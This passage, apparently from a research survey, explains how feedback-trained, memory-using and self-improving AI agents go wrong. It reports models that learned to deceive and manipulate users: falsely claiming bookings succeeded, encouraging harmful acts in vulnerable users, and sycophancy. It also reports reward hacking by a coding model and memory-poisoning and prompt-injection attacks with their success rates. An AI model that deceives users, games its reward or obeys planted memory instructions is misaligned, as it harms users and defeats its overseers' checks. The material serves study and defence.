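| Value Ann reports when she exaggerates | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total when Ann exaggerates | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The tutor now gives the examples-only lesson. Ann's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

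*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to prove that two published methods for learning from people who disagree are not strategyproof. A learning method is strategyproof if no rater can expect a better result by voting as if they had different preferences, whatever the other raters report. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises average value, as the tutor's developer does. MaxMin-RLHF maximises value for the worst-off rater, and Ann can manipulate it by making herself look worst off. The proof assumes both methods have unlimited data, so collecting more ratings wouldn't help.

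### One rater against a hundred

Ann's exaggeration reduced the total value by a quarter, but a single strategic rater can do far more damage. Suppose 101 people rate an assistant. Answer A is accurate, which is worth 0.01 to each of 100 raters and nothing to the last one, for a total of about 1. Answer B is worth 0.001 to the last rater and nothing to anyone else, and it is full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If the last rater votes as if the emoji were worth 1, B appears to have a slightly higher total than A. The assistant switches to B, and the true total falls from about 1 to 0.001.

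Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one strategic rater can bring the true value of the result arbitrarily close to zero under Pessimistic Social Welfare. The rater's false votes needn't look suspicious. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who values one answer 1 unit more than another picks it only about 73% of the time, which looks like an ordinary preference.

This worst case depends on honest raters who each care very little. If accuracy were worth 0.1 to each of the 100 honest raters, answer A would total about 10, and one person who can report a value of at most 1 would lose. Exaggeration is most dangerous where many people have a mild preference and one person has a strong interest.

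Without further assumptions, when there are *k* raters, any strategyproof method (one that never rewards exaggeration) can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting rules. With at least three options, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A rule that uses chance can only mix rules of these two kinds.

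Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. They all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. Giving that answer produces a total value of nearly 100, but following any one rater produces only about 1. Limiting the choice to two fixed answers is no better, because both might be worthless. A developer who insists on perfect protection from strategic voting can therefore lose about 99% of the value.

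### What a median rule costs

To escape this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and restrict the kinds of choices the agent faces. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. Use each person's votes to estimate how much that person values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of these weights across raters.
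3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

For example, five people might give jokes weights of −0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The mean and the median are both 0.2, so the assistant should joke. If the person at −0.4 reports −5 instead, the mean falls to −0.72, but the median stays at 0.2. That person could change the median only by reporting a weight above 0.2, which would raise it, the opposite of what they want.

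The guarantee requires that the agent can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. An assistant can probably add jokes without becoming less accurate, but Ann and Ben's tutor had to give up theory to provide more examples. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the example in which Ann profited from lying.

A strategic rater can still gain a little because the method only estimates the weights. The bound on this gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons the rater has made, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also cover the full range of things the agent might do. Paid raters could make enough varied comparisons, but users who rarely give feedback can't.

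The method also produces somewhat worse policies. The bound on the loss is √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of raters and *n* the number of comparisons per rater. This omits constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean. The second comes from estimation error, which the median rule makes *k* times larger in the bound. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, for eight times as many in total.

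A median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 60 people give jokes a weight of 0.1 and 40 people give them −1, the median is 0.1, so the assistant jokes even though the mean is −0.34. Recruiting more raters closes the gap between median and mean only if opinions are spread fairly evenly around the mean, although the bound's first term suggests that more raters are enough. In a lopsided group like this one, the gap remains however many people take part.

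Some researchers instead design payments that give users a reason to rate honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical, and a free chat service would have trouble paying millions of users.

### Agents that shape their own ratings

The median rule treats a user's preferences as fixed before the ratings begin. But a rating also depends on what the user believes and feels at that moment, and the agent can influence both.

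Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings would teach a model to influence the users who rate it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, language models simulated users who talked with the model and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model with KTO, using the best-rated conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated as negative examples. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped improving.

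| Type of conversation | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking help | Hearing no bad news about the booking | Claim that a failed booking had worked, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Taking the action and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users took the action |
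| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's view, however extreme |

Before this training, the model almost never behaved in these ways, except in some of its advice on risky actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The trained model told a chef with a history of heroin use that taking a small dose before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It also encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.

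These users sincerely reported their satisfaction, without exaggerating or trying to corrupt the model, but they were satisfied because of a lie. Those who asked for a restaurant table gave good ratings because they believed they had one, and they couldn't see the error message from the booking system.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Because many people would give a poor rating to a therapist who recommended heroin, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model could see notes about each user's history that portrayed some as gullible and others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in the vulnerable 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

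The other 98% of users didn't prevent this because their ratings only reflect how the model treated them. Suppose harmful encouragement earns 1 point more than good advice from a vulnerable user and 1 point less from anybody else. Encouraging everyone would change the model's average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.02.

The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a user's character, except that no attacker planted it. It further weakens the dilution argument, because honest users' votes on the same kinds of question can have little effect on the answers vulnerable users receive.

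The notes made vulnerable users easy to recognise. In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, the model could also learn to identify them from arbitrary traits, small differences in their first messages, or their later replies, though less reliably in some cases. A model that learns from paid raters usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. Personalised assistants lack this protection because they keep notes about their users.

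### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing conventional safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations. But they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

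The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and the harmful behaviour didn't disappear.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. When the system failed, the model didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This behavior is harder to detect than a false claim of success because it resembles considerate advice.

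The filter removed much of the openly harmful material from the therapy-style and political conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline examples that the filter accepted. A filter that judges each conversation separately can miss the cumulative effect of many small steps that each look acceptable.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original, and they found no difference for the model trained on users of whom 2% were vulnerable. When models had a private space to reason before answering, their reasoning showed some signs of deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified whatever training had rewarded, so a developer reading it might find a sincere-sounding case for giving bad advice.

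These results are good evidence that training can exploit users who reward harmful answers, but they don't show how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users liked, and they trained a small model on a few kinds of conversation. They acknowledge that the feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, though they find it plausible for at least some minorities of users. The 2% experiment makes this a modest assumption, since 2% of a service's 100 million users would be two million people.

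### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. The published account doesn't include a measurement of how much the thumbs signal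 contributed.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which mostly gave good results, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

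The A/B test was a poor check on this failure. Its measures included thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use. If flattery raises ratings during training, it will probably raise them in the A/B test too, so agreement between training and test results is weak evidence that the model is better for its users.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and other internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

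In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with a false booking, because the customer eventually reaches the restaurant and finds no table, but it may not help with flattery that a person never has reason to question. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behavioural problems, even when the metrics looked good.

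This episode supports Williams and colleagues' main concern, since real ratings seem to have pushed a major model towards telling people what they wanted to hear. The company noticed within days, which gives some grounds for optimism. But the people who noticed were interpreting a wide range of evidence, and the learning rule had no comparable way to detect the error.

### A coding model that updates every few hours

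Cursor goes further than OpenAI did and learns from users continuously. In each five-hour cycle, it collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from people using its coding model, Composer. Software turns their responses into rewards, and training adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if tests show no significant decline.

Jackson and colleagues explain that this approach avoids simulating the user, which is harder than simulating a computer. Because releases are frequent, the feedback also mostly concerns the current model, so training is less likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. An A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5 found modest gains: the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13%, and response times fell 10.3%.

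Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail and never received a negative reward for those tasks. Cursor responded by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

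In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because a good programmer also asks questions when instructions are unclear, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking. Without a change, the rate at which it edited code would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

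Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes this kind of cheating easier to expose. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat becomes much like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

That condition is hard to meet. In both exploits, people received worse help but the reward didn't reflect this. Cursor's monitoring revealed the excessive questions, which suggests that someone has to watch measures that the model isn't trained on. Users also have to notice the harm. They will quickly complain about code that crashes, but code that omits a security check can run without trouble for years. If the reward is higher for edits that people keep, the model will be rewarded for writing that code.

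The post does not discuss malicious users. Someone who deliberately keeps insecure edits and never complains produces the same signals as a satisfied customer, so the argument about unforgiving users doesn't apply to them. One person probably has little influence on billions of tokens. But Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, where each user would supply a larger share of the feedback. The short cycle lets Cursor replace a bad version within hours, but it also lets an attacker see the effect of an attempt and adjust it several times a day.

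### Correcting the reward from signs of distress

Cursor's staff repaired the reward after each exploit. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents learn to make such repairs themselves. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. They want most rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, because an expert who judges an action in advance may fail to recognise a good new idea.

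Their proposal has two levels. At the lower level, the agent pursues a reward that combines several measurements. If a user wants to get fitter, these might be heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the system adjusts that combination to improve the user's feedback. If the agent schedules so many walks that the user becomes exhausted and complains, the system could reduce the weight on steps and increase the weight on sleep. A small amount of human feedback would thus guide a large amount of independent learning.

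Silver and Sutton see a possible safety benefit in an agent that could recognise when its behaviour was causing concern or distress and change course. They use the thought experiment of an AI system that is told to make paperclips and uses up all the Earth's resources. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the system's reward before that happened. They also say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, that experiential learning will increase some risks, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

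The idea has attracted substantial investment. Fortune (2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment ever. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Soon after the proposal appeared, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticized it in detail in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that an agent rewarded for signals of human happiness can get more reward by forcing people to produce those signals, or by modifying people so that they do. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Changing the mix of measurements doesn't help if every available mix rewards something dangerous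 when a powerful agent pursues it far enough.

Byrnes accepts that developers can usually fix such problems today by switching an agent off, changing its reward and trying again. He worries about an agent that plans well enough to anticipate and prevent this, perhaps by hiding its intentions until nobody can stop it.

Sutton replied on X by 25 April 2025, and Byrnes responded with a thread. Silver had already said, in an interview that Byrnes quotes, that he didn't claim to have the answers and the approach needed an enormous amount of research. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that developers may have to solve much of the reward-cheating problem just to build extremely capable agents. Byrnes expects ordinary debugging to keep working on current systems, but he was writing about later ones in which reinforcement learning has a much larger role.

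Byrnes's most extreme scenarios remain speculative, but the proposal is vulnerable even without them because its upper level optimises user feedback. Williams and colleagues' small model learned to manipulate that signal without any long-term plan. The transplant patient in their experiment was delighted to have skipped a dose, so a system waiting for signs of distress would have received none until the patient became ill, when the damage might already have been permanent.

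People can also fake distress. If complaints change a booking agent's goals, a hotel owner could pose as an upset traveller whenever the agent recommends a competitor. An agent that responds quickly to real distress would respond just as quickly to fake distress, and making it wait for more evidence would delay help for real victims.

Designers could ask independent reviewers to supply some of the upper-level feedback. If the agent knew nothing about the reviewers and couldn't talk to them, it would have fewer ways to influence their ratings. The reviewers could also check records that users never see, including the booking system's error messages. With these, they would easily catch the false restaurant booking. The advice about tiring subtitles would be harder to catch, because they would have to notice that the agent began discouraging the user only after the booking system failed.

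## Agent memory assumes that recorded experience is true

Agents with long-term memory depend on the accuracy of their records, most of which they write themselves from web pages, emails and the output of other software. These records are usually text that the agent saves in one session (a single conversation or task) and reads in later ones. One false entry can change what the agent does for months, even though the model's weights stay the same.

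### How a stranger's claim becomes a recollection

Suppose an AI travel agent reads a hotel's website to check a price. The hotel's owner has added a line saying that business travellers in the city must now book through a particular agency, which the owner also runs. The claim can reach a later session in five steps.

1. The agent reads the page. Its language model receives the page, the user's request and its standing instructions as one stream of text, so it can't reliably tell who wrote which part. It trusts the page because the page turned up during a task the user asked for.
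2. The agent decides what to save. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways this happens: some text tells the agent to remember something, a standing instruction tells it to keep useful information, software summarises a long conversation, or the agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill. A rule about bookings looks useful whether or not it is true.
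3. The agent shortens what it saves. Its note says that business bookings go through the agency, but not that a hotel's website said so. The agent will trust this note because it wrote the note itself. Summaries also tend to keep whatever the source repeats, so the owner can improve the odds by repeating the claim.
4. Weeks later, the user asks for a hotel for a business trip. Software converts the request and each note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the notes most similar to the request. As *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, this ranking never checks trust. Some systems skip the search and load stored text by default, a difference that *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) builds into its model of these attacks.
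5. The agent books through the agency, treating the note as something it already knows.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes the third step as laundering, because the agent's own wording hides where the claim came from.

An injected instruction is text placed in a document to direct any agent that reads it. It ordinarily has to work while the agent is reading the document, but if the agent saves it to memory, it can work later. If the document is a web page, its owner can then delete the instruction, leaving nothing there for an investigator to find.

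*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this persistence in 288 cases. An agent first handled a task that exposed it to a malicious rule. The researchers then removed the rule's source, kept the agent's memory and gave it a normal task in a new session. Across two agent systems, each with two language models, agents that had retained a rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later decisions. In 56% of these sessions, on average, the agent made the attacker's choice but completed the task and showed no odd behaviour. In a separate test, putting four unrelated sessions in between reduced the share of agents that followed the rule by only five percentage points.

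These rates probably overstate the danger of a stray web page, because the first task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the researchers prompted it once more if it hadn't retained the rule.

Accurate records can also mislead an agent. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security system that observes a real attack and writes its own policy to prevent another. The policy blocks that attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. Harmful entries can also come from the model itself. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks.

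### Useful memory and secure memory

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attacks by an outsider who can't see the agent's memory and doesn't know which model the agent uses. They ran the attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the same language model.

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that put a malicious entry into memory | 34% | 67% |
| Stored entries that influenced a later session | 17% | 65% |
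| Attacks that did both | About 5% | About 43% |

The last row comes from multiplying the first two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. HERMES does worse because it saves information more freely and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it searches for them. The gap was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, of which OpenClaw stored 8% and HERMES 65%.

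Dash and colleagues conclude that features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. Their explanation is plausible and the gap is large, but the evidence comes from only two agents. The study also measured attacks and not usefulness, so it doesn't show how much useful memory HERMES would lose by adopting OpenClaw's approach.

### Poisoning by email

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attacker who can only send emails and calendar invitations. They combined five memory designs with four language models and gave each agent memories of a simulated working week. Over 16 scenarios, the agents stored about 98% of the malicious messages, and a planted memory changed what the agent did about 60% of the time on average.

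The attacker chooses in advance which request should bring the memory back, such as a request to email a client. The attacker then rewords the message until it closely resembles such requests, using a public collection of emails as a guide. This preparation seems to matter, since when the researchers sent a standard injected instruction instead, the agents stored it about as often, but it affected at most 17% of later requests, partly because the software rarely retrieved it.

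The design of the memory also affected activation rates. ExpeL, an agent that treats memories as examples of past attempts rather than as facts, had the lowest rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model.

### Following one planted text through many tasks

An attack that works in the next session may fade or spread afterwards. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) ran 155 sequences of tasks, up to 60 sessions long, with five memory systems. The attacker acts only once, by adding text to the output of one tool. The table gives results for the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work, such as banking.

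| Memory system | Later tasks in which the system retrieved the poison | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | The same, after the attacker refined the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Another language model refined the text by rewriting it over several rounds of trials against each memory system. With Letta, the rewriting mainly made the agent more likely to obey the text after retrieving it. Graphiti often stored the full text but returned only short facts from it, which could leave out the harmful part.

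The poison also spread to other entries. An agent that acts on a false note may save a record of what it did, which then seems to confirm the note. Among sessions that retrieved poison, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one entry that had been contaminated later when the original text was used, depending on the memory system. With the refined text, the range was 37% to 63%.

A long honest history offered some protection. In 31 of the sequences, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations, or roughly 500 messages. The agent then served the attacker in no more than 5.3% of later tasks, whichever memory system it used. With Letta, the rate was zero, compared with about 15% in similar sequences without the history. But with Memora, 45% of the sequences still contained at least one affected task. The honest entries help by competing with the poisoned ones for retrieval,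 so they should help least on subjects the user has seldom discussed.

### Entries that do harm only together

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when no single entry looks dangerous, using 1,227 cases on ten language models. The cases cover three kinds of attack.

- Direct corruption uses one openly harmful entry.
- Compositional corruption splits the harm among several plausible entries.
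- Dormant corruption uses an entry that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

For example, an office assistant might save three separate notes over a month, recording that a client has opened a second office, that this office handles signed contracts, and what its email address is. Each note would be ordinary on its own, but if the address belongs to an attacker, the three together would lead the assistant to send the attacker every signed contract.

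The table shows how often the agent's later answer matched the one the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Direct | Compositional | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before writing | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Preferring reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Checking entries before writing them to memory prevented 89% of the direct attacks that succeeded without the check, but only 56% of the compositional ones and 64% of the dormant ones. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot because the harm doesn't yet exist when the entry is checked. This explains the drop well, but "blind spot" overstates it, since the check still stopped more than half of these attacks.

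Preferring reliable sources worked best against compositional attacks and did little against the others. This is probably because compositional attacks only work if the agent retrieves several entries together, so excluding one can be enough to stop them. Combining defences worked best overall and reduced accuracy on tasks without an attack only from 94.4% to 93.8%. However, the researchers fixed the test cases in advance, so the results don't show how well an attacker who knew about the defences would do.

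### Why the success rates are hard to compare

These agents and attacks can't be reliably ranked by their percentages, because the attackers have different access and the researchers count different things as success.

| Study | What the attacker can do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Place content in pages, documents, messages or tool output, without knowing the model | A malicious entry in memory, then an effect in a later session |
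| Torres and colleagues | Send an email or invitation written to match a likely request, sometimes with inside knowledge of the workplace | A stored message, then a change in the agent's behaviour |
| Yang and colleagues | Add text to one tool's output and, in the stronger version, rehearse against the memory system | The agent pursues the attacker's goal in a later task |
| Gao and colleagues | Supply one or more entries through users, tools or other agents | A later answer that matches the attacker's |
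| Wang and colleagues | Control one outside document, or an instruction from a junior colleague | A decision that follows the rule, counting only agents that retained it |

The 98% storage rate for malicious emails and OpenClaw's 34% both measure how often an entry gets into memory, but most of the email agents save nearly everything they receive, while OpenClaw is selective. The 59% to 76% in *MemHarmBench* excludes attacks that failed at the storage stage.

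Comparisons within a study are more reliable. Torres and colleagues and MemoryDojo both found that Mem0, which extracts facts instead of saving whole messages, stored fewer attacks than most of the other designs.

### Screening what goes in

Designers can check a memory before the agent stores it, when software retrieves it, or just before the agent acts on it. In the strictest policy that Torres and colleagues tried, a language model scores each candidate memory on seven criteria, including who sent it and whether it could redirect messages. A second model then looks for signs that the message manipulated the first model.

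With three of the four language models, this policy admitted an average of 15% of malicious messages. With the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, it admitted 77%, so the check depends heavily on the model that runs it. A second screen at retrieval reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. The agents answered ordinary questions nearly as well as before. These attackers didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues expect that one who did might get around it.

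Looking for instructions works less well. In the same study, a detector based on ChatGPT caught 85% of malicious emails that gave orders, but only 6% of those that made the same point politely or as a statement of fact.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted plain false statements in an agent's memory, such as a wrong number of playlists. The test used 120 questions about a user's past conversations, with three false memories added for each. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the memory, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The memory system had a filter that caught 83% of injected instructions in a separate test, but it blocked none of the false statements. A false statement can look exactly like a true one, so the filter could not have caught them without already having the right answers.

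More generally, *SMSR* (2026) argues that a fixed rule can't provide a worst-case guarantee if it decides whether to use a memory by examining only the memory's text and the current request. An attacker with unlimited resources can always write a harmful entry that passes. Such a rule may still stop most real attacks, as the seven-point policy suggests.

### Giving trusted memories a higher score

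If a filter can't recognise a falsehood, the retrieval software can at least prefer memories from trusted channels. In the system that Karunanidhi tested, the score of a memory depends mainly on

*w*<sub>s</sub> × similarity + *w*<sub>t</sub> × trust

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content. The default weights were *w*<sub>s</sub> = 0.6 and *w*<sub>t</sub> = 0.15. A trusted memory therefore got a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, which an outside memory could overcome by being more similar to the question by 0.105/0.6 = 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and were more similar by 0.32. As this calculation predicts, the default setting made no measurable difference.

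Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35. An outside memory now needed a similarity advantage of 0.245/0.45, or about 0.54, and accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But to beat a trusted memory with a similarity of 0.5, an outside memory would need a similarity of about 1.04, and the maximum is 1. The new weights therefore exclude nearly all outside content, whether true or false. When Karunanidhi labelled the memories containing the right answers as outside content, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% even without an attack.

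Only two settings were tested, but an intermediate one seems unlikely to solve the problem, because an attacker can gain more than 0.32 by working harder on the wording. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of retrieved memories that come from outside, though nobody has tested this in the system yet. If the limit were three out of fifteen, an attacker could fill all three places but couldn't push out the other twelve. A true outside memory would also still have some chance of being among the three. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) instead records each memory's source and checks it before the agent takes a risky action.

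### Companies that plant recommendations

The best-documented attempts outside the laboratory come from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) described websites with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

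Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. Every case involved a real business. Some had apparently used ready-made tools that their makers advertise as a way to appear in more AI answers.

Microsoft observed these attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many entries lasted, or whether any assistant's advice changed. It did show, with a fictional website, that such a link could leave an entry in an assistant's memory. Its story about a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft also says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in its own assistant, Copilot.

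The report is therefore strong evidence that many businesses will try to influence what agents remember, though it doesn't establish much about the harm so far. Trust scores may have difficulty with these attempts because the request arrives as if the user had typed it, so a system that trusts its user most could give the company's claim its highest rating.

*Bad Memory* (2026) cites a more hostile case, a campaign that the security company Snyk documented on ClawHub, a public source of add-on skills for agents. Malicious skills altered agents' memory files so that the attack would persist. The paper also cites a successful attack by Cisco researchers on the memory of the coding agent Claude Code, but that was a demonstration.

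### What a person can find by reading

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Being able to do this is the main reason for thinking that what an agent learns is safer stored as text than in weights. The evidence on deletion supports this, but it comes from researchers who already knew which entries were planted. When Gao and colleagues removed those entries from what an agent retrieved, between 89% and 96% of its corrupted answers became clean, depending on the kind of attack.

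A careful reader would probably notice an instruction to favour an unfamiliar company, or a strange address for invoices. Reading can also reveal many dormant entries, such as a rule about the month-end report, which is visible all month but has no effect until the report is due.

A false fact that the reviewer can't check is much harder to spot, as is a stranger's claim restated in the agent's own words. Entries that are harmful only in combination are harder still, because a memory with 500 entries contains 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three. A reviewer could check just the dozen or so entries that the software retrieves for each request, since a harmful combination has to appear there to have any effect. But a person would have to read them before every important action, so in practice another program would do the checking.

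People also need a reason to inspect the memory. In more than half of the sessions that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent finished its work normally while following the planted rule, so its user would have seen nothing wrong. Even if the user found and deleted the original entry, later entries that repeat it could keep the attack going. An operator could remove those too by restoring the whole memory to a date before the attack, but this would also discard every legitimate entry made since then. The longer the attack goes unnoticed, the more of these entries would be lost.

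## Self-improvement assumes trustworthy experience, graders and predecessors

An agent that only stores memories still works the way its developers built it. Many newer agents also turn their records of finished tasks into standing instructions, new tools or training data, so a deception can change how the agent works as well as what it remembers.

### Four parts and an update rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a self-improving agent as a language model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow, which is the order in which the agent carries out its steps. An update rule *f* revises these parts after each task:

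new parts = *f*(current parts, record of the task, feedback)

The feedback comes from the environment or from the agent's own critique. Designers choose the update rule *f* to maximize performance over a long series of tasks. Safety affects that choice only if the performance measure includes it. The rule also doesn't check who shaped the record or the feedback. Because each update uses the parts produced by the last one, one false record can influence every later version.

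*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. The first uses the workaround but doesn't retain it. The second saves it as a skill, gets a high score for the task and uses it again, and a model trained on that agent's work may learn it too. Both agents make the same initial mistake, but only the second is in a process that selects the mistake and passes it on.

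### What four designs take on trust

A skill library is a collection of reusable instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task seems to match. Voyager, a 2023 agent, adds code to its library only after the code passes a check in the environment. The safety argument is that a method that worked before will probably work again. This argument holds only if both the task and the check are trustworthy, because an attacker who sets the task can make a harmful habit look like the reason for success.

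A self-rewarding language model writes several answers to a question, scores them itself, and uses preference tuning to favour the ones it scored highest. The method is meant to improve the model's grading along with its writing, so that supervision keeps up with ability. But if the grader has a blind spot, the model learns from answers that exploit it. Gong and colleagues point out that revising a grader on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots.

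Other agents rewrite the program that runs their language model. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which Gong and colleagues discuss, reports that its agent scored better on benchmarks after doing this. Such an agent relies on the benchmark and on its earlier code, which helps decide what to change next. Better scores don't establish that the agent is still safe, so developers test each new version before adopting it.

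Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification builds a series of models. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of the current model to answer. In distillation, a new model learns to give the combined answers directly. The safety argument is inductive. If the current model is trustworthy, a careful person working with its copies should give trustworthy answers, and so should a new model that faithfully imitates those answers. The safety of each round therefore depends on the previous round's model being trustworthy.

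### How a task record becomes a skill

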